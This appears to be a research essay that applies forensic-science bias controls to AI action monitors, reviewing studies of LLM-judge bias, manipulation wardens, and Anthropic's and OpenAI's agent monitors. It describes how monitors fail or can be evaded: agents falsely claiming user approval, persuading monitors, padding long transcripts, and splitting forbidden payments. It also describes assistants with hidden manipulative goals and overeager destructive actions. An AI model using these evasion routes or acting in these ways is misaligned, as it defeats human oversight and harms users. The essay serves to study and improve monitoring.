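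A verdict's probability also indicates how likely cues are to reverse it. In most of the tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a decision model gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone and citations on the better answer were exceptions and reversed even confident verdicts.

### Extra information that helps and misleads

Judges need some of the material that sways them, as the FBI's examiners needed Mayfield's fingerprint. For LLM judges, the nearest equivalents are a reference answer, which shows what a good response looks like, and a rubric, which lists the criteria for scoring.

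*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of reference answers and rubrics on six models, using 1,056 pairs of answers from 12 kinds of task. On ordinary pairs, a reference answer raised every model's accuracy, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points, and rubrics helped five of the six. The researchers then had another model alter the weaker answer in each pair to exploit the reference or the rubric. On these altered pairs, every judge did worse with the extra information than without it. The largest drop was 4.5 points, for DeepSeek-R1 with a reference answer. Several of the other drops were a fraction of a point, too small to mean much individually, although all twelve went the same way.

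The effects were much larger in a second set of 400 harder cases that targeted one weakness at a time. In mathematics, the models had to find the error in a solution with the official solution in view. When the faulty solution imitated the official one's style, GPT-4o-mini missed the error in 55% of the cases where it had previously found it, compared with 8% without the imitation. In creative writing, judges tended to give similar scores on every criterion even when a text was weaker on some of them, which psychologists call a halo effect in people.

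Li and colleagues also gave judges a long list of criteria and role-played dialogues with up to 20 known faults. The judges never reported more than about 15. Asking about each criterion separately removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none. A monitor with a long policy to enforce might face the same choice between missing violations and raising false alarms.

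Writing out the reasoning before giving a verdict seems to help models resist cruder influences. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with and without this step. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, gave the same verdict more often with reasoning when the answers swapped places (91% against 83% without), when the prompt claimed that a majority preferred one answer (92% against 87%), and when the prompt included an irrelevant fact about one of the assistants (94% against 89%). Padding the worse answer changed the most verdicts, with consistency at 83% with reasoning and 74% without. Some of the improvement may come from less random variation, because these figures do not subtract the verdict changes that would occur if the same prompt were repeated.

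Reasoning also raised this model's accuracy by 10.5 points, with 1.8 times the computation. Showing it seven worked examples instead added 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation. On safety questions, however, which probably matter most for monitors, a detailed rubric worked better than reasoning. Accuracy was 95% with the rubric, 88% with reasoning and 84% with neither. Jayarao and colleagues think this is because judging safety means applying a specific policy, which a rubric can spell out.

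Li and colleagues found, however, that models trained to reason lost more accuracy on altered answers than similar models without that training. DeepSeek-R1 lost 3.4 points on average, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 1.3. The two findings are compatible if reasoning helps a model dismiss obviously irrelevant material, such as a popularity claim, but also gives it more opportunity to build on material that looks relevant, such as a reference answer. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a monitor that reasons at length would be fairly resistant to a stray remark about an agent's popularity but less resistant to a plausible claim that an action was approved.

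### What reduces bias in LLM judges, and at what cost

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias in five models: two Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. One test used 400 ordinary pairs of answers that people had already rated. Another used 200 adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer had some superficial appeal. The ranges below show the change from a minimal prompt across all five models, in percentage points.

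| Method | Calls to the model | Agreement with people, ordinary pairs | Correct choices, adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against a rubric | 1 | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Reason step by step | 1 | +0.2 to +7.3 | 0 to +13.0 |
| Ask in both orders, call disagreement a tie | 2 | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
| All three combined | 2 | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

On ordinary pairs, the combination worked best for three of the models and raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58% to 69.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71% at about a tenth of a cent per judgment, compared with about 1.5 cents for Claude. Nothing made a statistically clear difference for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

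The adversarial pairs reversed part of this ranking. Asking in both orders made all five models worse, because a judge whose verdict changes with the order records a tie, and a tie is always wrong when one answer is plainly better. Step-by-step reasoning was the only method that did not harm any model on either test. A monitor usually reads one transcript, with no second answer to swap, so reasoning and rubrics are the methods in this comparison that apply most directly to monitors.

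The methods also left some biases largely in place. Four of the five models strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time. Reasoning reduced this preference but did not remove it, and no method reduced the preference for longer answers in every model. An agent that writes reports with headings and bullet points could therefore gain some undeserved credit from a monitor, although Soumik did not test monitors.

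### Wardens that read manipulative conversations

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested models that have to deal with an author who is trying to manipulate someone, which a judge comparing two essays seldom does. Each model, called a "warden", reads a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. After each of the assistant's messages, the warden can stay silent or send the user a private note, but it cannot block anything.

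In the main experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an assistant's help: whom to hire, which files a programming agent could open, which strategy to pitch to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of these decisions, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as earning a fund's high broker fee or gaining access to the user's whole home directory. Only some participants had a warden. The assistant was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

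Adding a warden cut the manipulative assistant's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. The rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file access task and 38 in the board pitch. It fell by only 19 points in the hiring task, which could have been chance.

Wardens also made users of honest assistants 8.6 points less likely to make the right decision. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. If spoiling an honest conversation were as bad as allowing a manipulation, this warden would do more good than harm only if more than about one conversation in five were manipulative (8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 35.0) ≈ 20%). The real harm to honest conversations is probably smaller, because some users who refused file access offered a sensible alternative, such as uploading just the file the assistant needed.

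Wachowiak and colleagues also built a simulated benchmark, COAX-Bench, in which a language model plays the user. Across 14 scenarios, wardens cut the manipulators' success from 34.7% to 12.3%, and honest assistants' success fell by 14.8 points. The warden's capability made little difference. Manipulators succeeded 13.5% of the time against a warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% against one as capable as the manipulator. Manipulation succeeded 23 points less often with notes that explained the problem than with a fixed warning. Simulated users followed the wardens' advice more closely than real users did, so the simulation is better for comparing wardens than for predicting what people will do.

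Advising a user is easier than ruling on what a stronger model does, so a weak model that advises well may not be safe as a judge. A warden only needs to notice that the assistant is applying pressure or asking for more than the task requires, not know which candidate is best. It gets another chance after every message, and if it misses them all, the user may still notice the manipulation. The user can also ignore a false alarm. In the branches case, an adviser could point out that no approval appears in the user's messages and suggest asking. A monitor that rules on the case has to decide whether "old branches" included the shared ones, and the deletion goes ahead if it wrongly decides that they were. But advice only works if someone is there to read it, and many agents run unattended.

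The manipulators in these experiments were also trying to persuade the user, and their instructions did not mention a warden. *Persuasion Attacks Can Decrease Effectiveness of CoT Monitoring* found that agents can argue monitors into approving actions that the monitors' policy forbids, and that they succeed more often when the monitors read the agents' reasoning.

### Human biases with and without a counterpart

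Researchers have demonstrated effects in language models that resemble several of the influences on forensic examiners, some more closely than others.

| In forensic examiners | In language models |
|---|---|
| Context changes how much similarity counts as a match | Demonstrated: context changes how readily models flag code, without better detection (Shahriar and colleagues) |
| Reference material distorts the reading of the evidence | Demonstrated in LLM judges that see a reference answer (Li and colleagues) |
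| Examiners rarely recognise bias in their own work | A similar gap: explanations rarely mention the labels that change verdicts (Marioriyad and colleagues) |
| A shocking crime stirs emotion | Partly: emotional wording changes verdicts, but this concerns the style of an answer and not the gravity of a case (Lukassen and colleagues) |
| The first candidate on a list gets more matches | Strong in LLM judges from 2024, nearly gone in those from 2026 (Lukassen and colleagues) |
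| Other people's opinions carry weight | A claimed majority hardly affects the newest LLM judges (Lukassen and colleagues), but an earlier scan result does change verdicts on code (Shahriar and colleagues) |
| Facts about a suspect's background affect the comparison | Little sign of it for gender and ethnicity labels, but labels for education and age do change verdicts (Marioriyad and colleagues) |

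The evidence on gender and ethnicity is limited because the experiments used one sentence that stated outright which group a person belonged to. Real transcripts reveal this through names, dialect or subject matter, and a model could react differently to those cues.

These experiments have not shown that AI monitors have any counterpart to fatigue over a working day, loyalty to colleagues or fear for one's career. A model can still do worse on a very long transcript, as the ceiling of 15 faults suggests, but a fresh call removes the cause. Models also change much faster than professions. Position bias in LLM judges shrank from a serious problem to a minor one in about two years, probably because developers trained the models better.

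## What should a monitor be allowed to see?

A sentence that an operator removes from a transcript can't sway the monitor. Forensic laboratories take the same approach when they keep confessions and criminal records from fingerprint examiners. Deciding what to withhold is hard because a monitor that sees too little can't tell a reckless deletion from one the user asked for.

### Task-relevant information

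The standard account of the forensic rule is *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, by the National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the US government. The Commission held that examiners should use only task-relevant information, meaning what they need to draw conclusions about the question at hand by applying an accepted method to the physical evidence they are examining. A fingerprint examiner may need to know that a print came from a curved bottle, because curvature distorts ridges, but does not need to know whether the suspect has a criminal record.

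Thompson expresses this test in terms of probabilities. Let *E* be what the examiner observes in the two prints, *H* the hypothesis that they come from the same finger, and *A* the alternative that they do not. A piece of context *C* is task-relevant if it changes the probability of those observations under either hypothesis:

*p*(*E* | *H*, *C*) ≠ *p*(*E* | *H*) or *p*(*E* | *A*, *C*) ≠ *p*(*E* | *A*)

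Suppose a certain discrepancy appears in 80% of different-finger pairs. Among same-finger pairs, it appears in only 5% if the trace came from a flat surface, but in 40% if the surface was curved. The discrepancy then counts against a match by a factor of 16 on a flat surface and 2 on a curved one, so the examiner needs to know about the surface. A confession changes none of these percentages. It may well make *H* more likely, but the court can take that into account without the examiner's help.

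Information can be relevant at one stage of a case and irrelevant at another. A witness's account helps decide which objects to test for fingerprints, but it should not affect the comparison of the prints. Some laboratories therefore divide the work between a case manager and examiners. The case manager knows the whole file, talks to the police, decides which tests the case needs, and gives each examiner only the information the test requires. Examiners can learn the rest after recording a result. Thompson's *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* recommends this arrangement because it addresses both the worry that knowing the facts of a case will bias examiners and the opposite worry that not knowing them will lead examiners to ask the wrong questions.

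When the National Commission on Forensic Science invited comments on a draft, the laboratory directors' association asked whether small laboratories could control what their examiners see. The drafters replied that a case manager was only one option, and their document suggests that even two examiners could manage each other's cases. When another commenter said that electronic filing systems might make this difficult, the drafters answered that laboratories should change the software, because what examiners see should depend on what they need, not on how a programmer set up the system. Operators of AI monitors face a similar problem because developers design transcripts for running agents. A monitor that receives the whole transcript sees whatever the agent needed to see, whether or not the monitor needs it.

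### Who decides what is relevant?

Forensic examiners often disagree about what they need to know. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *What do Forensic Analysts Consider Relevant to their Decision Making?*, asked 183 analysts in four disciplines to classify 16 types of information as essential, irrelevant, or something they would review if available. Analysts agreed completely on only three of the 64 combinations of discipline and information type, and directly contradicted each other on 45. But more than three-quarters of the analysts agreed on 36 of the 64, and most analysts outside crime scene investigation considered personal information about suspects and victims irrelevant.

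Some laboratories also ask for information they don't need. In *Do evidence submission forms expose latent print examiners to task-irrelevant information?*, Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019) found that about one in six of the request forms they examined asked for details that could easily bias a fingerprint comparison and had no discernible relevance to it.

Some forensic questions can't be answered without the context. A pathologist who has to decide whether a gunshot death was suicide or homicide often needs to know how the body was found. Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, gave 252 people involved in death investigations the same autopsy photographs of four gunshot deaths, with a background story that suggested either suicide or homicide. With the suicide stories, participants made 153 final decisions of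 suicide and 25 of homicide. With the homicide stories, they made 10 of suicide and 181 of homicide. (Nearly half of the possible final answers were missing.)

These results show how much the stories influenced the participants, but not that the participants were wrong to use them. In one case, police officers opened fire on the woman in the homicide story, while in the suicide story she hid behind a car before officers heard a single shot. A pathologist who ignored that difference would do a worse job. Relying on such stories is risky, though, because they come from people who may be mistaken or have a stake in the outcome.

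Curley, Munro and colleagues dispute how harmful irrelevant context is. In *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, they argue that it may sometimes make examiners more accurate, and point out that most experiments have not reproduced the conditions of real casework. Thompson's reply about double counting assumes that someone other than the examiner makes the final decision.

That reply is weaker when a monitor decides alone whether a command will run, because the monitor then does the work of both the examiner and the court. It has to judge whether the user authorised the action, which is closer to a pathologist's task than a fingerprint examiner's. Withholding text from such a monitor is therefore justified only if the text would mislead it more than inform it.

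In the branches case, whether the user approved the deletion during the session depends entirely on what the user wrote. Once the monitor has all the user's messages, the agent's claim of approval can change the monitor's opinion but not the correct answer. The list of branches on the server is different because it might show that colleagues are still working on some of them, which the user's messages do not reveal. The argument against showing the monitor the agent's claim also fails if the user gave approval outside the session, such as in a conversation in the office. A cautious monitor would then have to ask whether the user had approved.

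Withholding too much information is also a fault under forensic standards. The interpretation standard from the international standards body ISO (2025) requires laboratories to reduce cognitive bias and to take all task-relevant information into account.

### What Anthropic's monitor sees

The monitor behind Claude Code's auto mode reads only part of the transcript. As Anthropic first described the system, ordinary permission rules let the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages and starting helper agents, go to the monitor, which was then Claude Sonnet 4.6. The monitor receives the user's messages and the executable part of the agent's tool calls (its requests to run a command or use another program). The software removes the agent's prose, the descriptions the agent attaches to its commands, and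 everything the tools returned.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the monitor into a bad decision. It removes tool outputs mainly because attackers can plant instructions in them, and it argues that the monitor rarely needs them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to an outside address "for validation", and the agent tries to follow it. The monitor never sees the file, but it can see that the user didn't ask for this.

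Anthropic also tested the monitor with the agent's messages and the tool outputs put back, and it did worse on a test set of real overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that shorter transcripts are easier to read and leave less room for the agent's own framing. When the monitor saw only tool calls, without even the user's messages, it missed fewer dangerous actions than with any other input, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. The same command can come from a request to delete one finished branch or from a misreading of "clean up old branches", and the monitor can't tell which without the user's messages.

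These tests support Anthropic's choice only weakly. Anthropic published no figures for the alternatives, and the test set has just 52 actions, so a modest difference could be due to chance. It also describes adding the prose and the tool outputs at the same time, so it is unclear which of them worsened the results.

Both stages of the monitor, the quick filter and the careful reading of what it flags, receive the same text. Together, they had a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions and missed 17% of the 52 overeager ones. They also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out, while the first stage alone missed 1.8%.

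The second stage can only release actions, because it never sees those that the first has let through. If *m*₁ is the first stage's miss rate and *r* is the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage releases, then

total miss rate = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*r*

Anthropic's first stage had a miss rate of 6.6% and the two stages together had a miss rate of 17%, so *r* is about 11%. The second stage also released about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. This trade-off suits a programmer who wants to work with few interruptions, but not a setting where a single deletion would be a disaster.

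In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor wrongly took a real remark or approval from the user to cover the agent's action. Removing more text would not fix these misses, because the monitor needs to see the user's messages. Anthropic had already instructed the monitor to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It tried further changes to the instructions, but found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

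### What OpenAI's monitor sees

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. When an action needs to go outside the sandbox, a monitor called Auto-review can decide in the user's place. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the monitor receives a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action that needs approval. The transcript omits the agent's hidden reasoning. The monitor can also look things up without changing anything, but it rarely does.

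| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible prose | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Tool calls | Yes, without the agent's descriptions | Yes, the relevant ones |
| Tool outputs | No | Yes, the relevant ones |
| Can look things up | No | Yes, but rarely does |

In the branches case, Auto-review could see the list the server returned and could in principle check whether anyone had worked on those branches recently. It could also read the agent's false claim that the user had approved.

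OpenAI makes real approvals easier to recognise in Codex. If Auto-review blocks an action, the user can approve that exact action for a single retry. The Codex software then adds a marker of the approval to the material the monitor reads, so the monitor doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim that the user approved. The monitor can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

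*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three it stopped to ask the user, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

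The safety tests used mostly synthetic cases. Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions in three categories of attack: running outside code, exposing secrets and uploading data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data, mainly because the monitor rated the added cases as not serious enough to block, and the researchers often agreed. On the hard version of the MonitoringBench benchmark, Auto-review caught 96.1% of the attacks. An attack counted as caught if the monitor would have refused any action in the transcript, even a harmless one.

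Trębacz and colleagues report that both people and automated attackers misled Auto-review into approving commands the user had not authorised. It also never reviews what an agent does inside the sandbox, and an agent that hides its intentions could make a harmful request look ordinary. They therefore recommend using other kinds of monitoring alongside it, including chain-of-thought monitoring.

### Why the two companies' figures cannot be compared

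OpenAI's 90.3% corresponds to a miss rate of 9.7%, compared with Anthropic's 17%, but the two rates are hard to compare because the test cases differed. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards, while OpenAI's were synthetic and may have been more blatant. Anthropic's small sample also leaves its true miss rate uncertain.

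False-alarm rates are also hard to compare. OpenAI's monitor accepted 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, but the other 0.9% isn't a false-positive rate, because some of those requests may have been dangerous ones that users approved carelessly. The rate also depends on the denominator. In OpenAI's snapshot, seven refusals are about 1% of the actions the monitor reviewed but only 0.07% of all actions. In addition, Anthropic's permission rules send its monitor a different mix of actions than OpenAI's sandbox does.

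The two systems also use different models and policies, so even a fair comparison between them would not show whether tool outputs help or harm a monitor. To find out, someone would have to run the same monitor on the same cases with and without tool outputs, and publish the results.

### What removal costs

When Anthropic removes tool outputs, its monitor loses track of where the agent got its information. One user in Anthropic's incident log asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. If the user never gave a job number, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect the monitor from planted instructions. A monitor with the same restriction would also struggle to judge a command that runs an existing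 script if the script's contents appeared only in a tool output.

No amount of intelligence can make up for evidence that is missing entirely. Take a test set with equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable cases. The best accuracy that any monitor can reach is

½ + *d*/2

where *d* is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if the visible text is distributed identically in the two kinds of case, and 1 if the two kinds never produce the same text. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested a setting in which *d* was 0. Monitors scored between 49.6% and 50.3%, the same as guessing, whether the session had 2 turns or 64.

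Removing text can lower *d* but never raise it, so an ideal monitor would never do better with less of the transcript. Anthropic's monitor did, so the extra text must have confused or misled it more than it helped. If that is the reason for removing text, the right amount to remove depends on the monitor, because a stronger one might make good use of tool outputs that would mislead a weaker one. Operators would then need to repeat Anthropic's comparison whenever they change models.

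### Should monitors read the agent's reasoning?

Removing the chain of thought also removes evidence of why an agent acted. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured the effect of this using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Monitors had to determine, for example, whether an agent had relied on a planted hint or cheated on a programming task. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, also found that a weak monitor gained more from extra computation when it could read the chain of thought.

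This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that its monitor did worse when it could see the agent's text, because the monitors had different tasks. An agent that copies an answer from a hint may produce the same output as one that works it out, so a monitor that has to detect copying needs to read the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's monitor has to decide whether the user authorised an action, and the user's messages are the best evidence of that.

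The agents also differed in what their reasoning could reveal. Anthropic's test cases were overeager agents, which sincerely try to help but go too far. Anthropic notes that such agents have no hostile reasoning to find. They mostly give reasons why the action is sensible, and a monitor that reads those reasons may accept them. An agent that knowingly cheats is more likely to write something incriminating.

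An agent's reasoning may also be more candid than its visible messages. OpenAI asked agents follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy", and gave monitors either the answers alone or the answers with the reasoning behind them. The answers alone helped less. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming when they reply to users but reveal more in their reasoning. Adding an agent's visible messages to a monitor's input may therefore expose the monitor to much of the agent's persuasion while adding few admissions of wrongdoing. Anthropic reports no test that added only the reasoning.

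There are still good reasons to be cautious about letting monitors read an agent's reasoning. The earlier research on persuasion found that agents could talk monitors into approving forbidden actions more often when the monitors read the agents' reasoning. The reasoning could also become less informative. OpenAI found no meaningful decline over two of its large training runs, but it warns that changes in training or much larger runs could cause one. Even in its 2025 tests, one evaluation of reasoning about flattering the user gave very poor results.

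Operators can use more than one monitor. Anthropic describes blocking by action and monitoring the chain of thought as complementary. Rules about actions can catch an agent that conceals its motives, and the chain of thought may reveal a bad plan when the agent's actions look harmless. Both companies keep the hidden reasoning away from the monitor that approves actions, where a persuasive argument can get a harmful action approved immediately. A separate monitor can read the reasoning and raise an alarm, as long as it cannot cancel a block. Otherwise, an agent could again argue for its own approval.

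### Long transcripts

Even harmless text can make a monitor less accurate by lengthening the transcript. *The Oversight Gap* also tested monitors on longer versions of cases they could solve. The average score fell gradually, but no individual monitor followed that pattern. Some hardly declined, while two of the seven fell from near-perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones. Nothing in the short-session results predicted which monitors would decline sharply. An operator therefore has to test a monitor on transcripts as long as those it will read in practice. Otherwise an agent could escape notice by doing harmless work for a long time before doing something dangerous.

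Length can also make monitors suspicious of everything. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested seven Claude models, the newest from the 4.5 generation, on sessions in which an agent read a user's emails and paid money that the user owed to friends. In the bad sessions, the agent might send a payment to an address with one letter changed, for example, or split a forbidden transfer into several small ones. The researchers added irrelevant email and file searches until some sessions exceeded 50,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads), or very roughly 37,000 English words. The monitor gave each session a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated

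suspicion gap = average score of bad sessions − average score of acceptable ones

The gap is useful because a monitor can catch every bad session by giving all sessions a 4, but its gap would then be zero. With an ordinary monitor, the gap shrank to about zero in the longest sessions. Among sessions longer than 30,000 tokens, some acceptable ones scored higher than bad ones.

Some monitors did better with less of the record. Yang and colleagues found that it helped to extract the facts and score them in separate steps. One model reads the whole transcript and writes a neutral list of relevant events, and another scores only the list. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this kept the gap above 1.5 for most kinds of violation in the longest sessions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest model, gained little on the more complex violations.

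Part of the improvement may have come from better instructions. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, specifying what sort of facts to collect. The ordinary monitor had one general prompt, which included the surprising advice that "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious". A fairer test would have given the ordinary monitor the same specific guidance. The neutral lists also sometimes made small payments look so bland that the scoring model failed to recognise them as a forbidden transfer split into pieces.

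Like a forensic case manager, the extractor reads the full text, including anything that might mislead it. If it omits a payment, the scoring model will have no record of it. In the branches case, an extractor that accepted the agent's claim could list "user approved the deletion" as a fact, which would make the claim look more trustworthy than it did in the agent's own words. A careful extractor would write "agent stated that the user had approved" and quote the user's messages separately.

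Ordinary software can do some of this sorting without a language model. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to group each request in a session with the actions and responses that followed it, keeping links to the original text. They tested this on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. In real programming sessions, the models had to find the decision that a user later objected to, without seeing the objection. The organised version raised the score for seven of the eight, from 0.38 to 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 5, and lowered it very slightly for the other. On tests involving whole collections of code, it also beat direct access to the original material in most settings, whereas RepoGraph, another method of organising code, usually did worse than direct access.

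An agent can't persuade a fixed rule that selects what the monitor sees, but its lies can still get through because the rule can't recognise them. In programming sessions, Sun and colleagues' software kept the agent's prose as evidence, along with its tool calls and their results. If the agent falsely claimed that the user had approved a deletion, the monitor would still see that claim unless the operator also removed the agent's prose.

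## In what order should a monitor see the evidence?

A monitor has to see some of the material that might mislead it, just as a fingerprint examiner has to look at the suspect's print. Forensic scientists withhold such material until the examiner has recorded a judgment without it.

### From sequential unmasking to LSU

The method began in forensic DNA analysis. A DNA profile lists the variants, called alleles, that a person has at certain places in the genome. A crime-scene sample may contain DNA from several people, and some alleles may be too faint for the test to detect. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may accept a doubtful signal as a real allele because the suspect has it, and may blame the test when one of the suspect's alleles is missing from the sample's results.

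Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a procedure to prevent this:

1. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample without seeing anyone's profile. The written record covers the alleles present, the number of contributors, the chance that the test missed something, and the alleles that would include or exclude a person.
2. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there anyway, such as the victim, and updates the record.
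3. The laboratory calculates how common the profiles that would fit are in the population.
4. The analyst compares the suspects' profiles with the record.

The analyst has already written down what would exclude a person, so they would find it hard to decide later that a missing allele doesn't matter. Krane and colleagues point out that laboratories already interpret samples this way when they have no suspect and must search a database for one.

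The 2008 procedure let analysts revise their first interpretation as much as they liked after seeing the reference material, provided that they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documentation makes a biased change visible but does not prevent it. Their stricter version, linear sequential unmasking (LSU), works as follows:

1. The examiner studies the trace evidence alone.
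2. The examiner records each judgment and a level of confidence, such as green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable.
3. The examiner sees the reference material and makes the comparison.
4. The examiner documents every change to the original judgments.
5. The laboratory restricts which changes it accepts.

Examiners should be able to make some changes, because the reference material sometimes reveals a real oversight. Dror and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could cap the number or proportion of changes, or let examiners add to their original analysis but not delete from it. The limit could also depend on how confident the examiner was in the original judgment. Examiners could revise a tentative judgment if they explained why, but for a confident one the laboratory could require a blind review by a colleague or prohibit the change.

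In the Mayfield error, the examiner changed five of the seven features first marked in the trace. A cap on changes would probably have prevented so many changes. An add-only rule would have preserved the seven original readings, but the examiner could still have added features that only Mayfield's print suggested.

Recording confidence can also show early on that a trace may need more than one examiner. Dror and colleagues suggest that when an examiner is unsure about much of the trace, several examiners should assess it independently and reach a consensus before any of them sees the reference material.

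### Ranking information with LSU-E

LSU was designed for comparisons between a trace and a known sample, but many experts, such as pathologists and crime scene investigators, do other kinds of work. In 2021 Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version, LSU-E, for forensic decisions of any kind. It also aims to make experts more consistent, even where nothing biases them. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned it into a worksheet. The user rates each piece of information from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

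- Biasing power: how strongly it pushes an examiner towards a particular conclusion
- Objectivity: how little room it leaves for different interpretations
- Relevance: how essential it is to the task

The worksheet in effect scores subjectivity and irrelevance, so lower ratings are better. Examiners should see information with high ratings later, if at all. For the Mayfield case, the table uses the ratings that Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest for each type of information.

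| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 | Analyse and document it first |
| Mayfield's own print | 4 | 4 | 1 | Reveal it after that analysis |
| Ranking from the computer search | 4 | 4 | 3 | Hide it during the initial comparison |
| First examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold it from the second examiner |
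| Mayfield's background | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withhold it |

The ranking needs the most elaborate procedure. A colleague runs the search and shuffles the candidates, and the examiner compares them with the trace in the shuffled order. The examiner then sees the ranking and similarity scores, and must document and justify any change of mind.

The worksheet has no formula for combining the ratings. Mayfield's print scores 1 for irrelevance and 4 for biasing power, so the examiner would see it early based on the first rating and late based on the second. A sensible reading is that relevance determines whether the examiner sees something, and the other two criteria determine when. Quigley-McBride and colleagues also let laboratories decide how high a rating must be before they withhold something altogether.

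Experts who apply such criteria may still disagree about the best order. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of abuse using a video of the police interview, its transcript and the suspect's statement. Otgaar and colleagues think LSU-E favours starting with the video, then the transcript, then the statement, because the video is the original evidence. Only 16 respondents chose that order, while 19 would have read the transcript before watching the video. Some respondents worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them.

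### Does the order make judgments more accurate?

The biologist Jeffrey Wells objected to the 2008 proposal. He argued that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, so laboratories that adopted the proposal "wouldn't know whether or not any good had been done". Krane and colleagues agreed that the question needed research, but thought it foolish to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune to such a common human tendency.

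Very few experiments have directly tested the procedure since then, and their results are less encouraging than the claim in CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025). That guide, from a publicly funded US research centre, describes LSU-E as effective "at any point in the analyst's workflow".

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested the effect of information order on 308 people, most of whom had no experience of assessing criminals. Participants read about a fictitious man convicted of rape and estimated his risk of reoffending. They first used a standard scale based on his age and criminal record, which gave a below-average risk. They then said whether their own assessment would be higher, lower or the same. One group saw only the facts that the scale required. A second group also read details that made him seem dangerous,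 such as a lack of empathy with the victim, before using the scale. A third group read them afterwards.

Of those who never saw the details, 48% departed from the scale's result, almost always upwards. So did 76% of those who saw the details at the start and 72% of those who saw them later. The data were about 7.5 times more likely if the delay made no difference than if it helped. That ratio fell to 2.75 when Oberlader and Verschuere excluded the 76 people who had used the scale incorrectly, so the delay may still help slightly.

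*Blind to the Truth?* reports a similar result for 467 people who scored a victim's statement on four criteria and then rated its overall credibility. Information about the case did not affect the scores, but it strongly biased the final rating. Delaying the information until after the scoring did not protect against this bias.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride criticised the experiment on reoffending because LSU-E would have excluded the irrelevant details. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, replied that forensic psychologists have little guidance on what is relevant and often use such details. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride also objected that participants learned the correct result of the scale before giving their own assessment, which doesn't happen in real cases. Oberlader and Verschuere explained that they wanted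 everyone to start from the same score. They agreed that other parts of LSU-E, such as documenting changes, still need testing.

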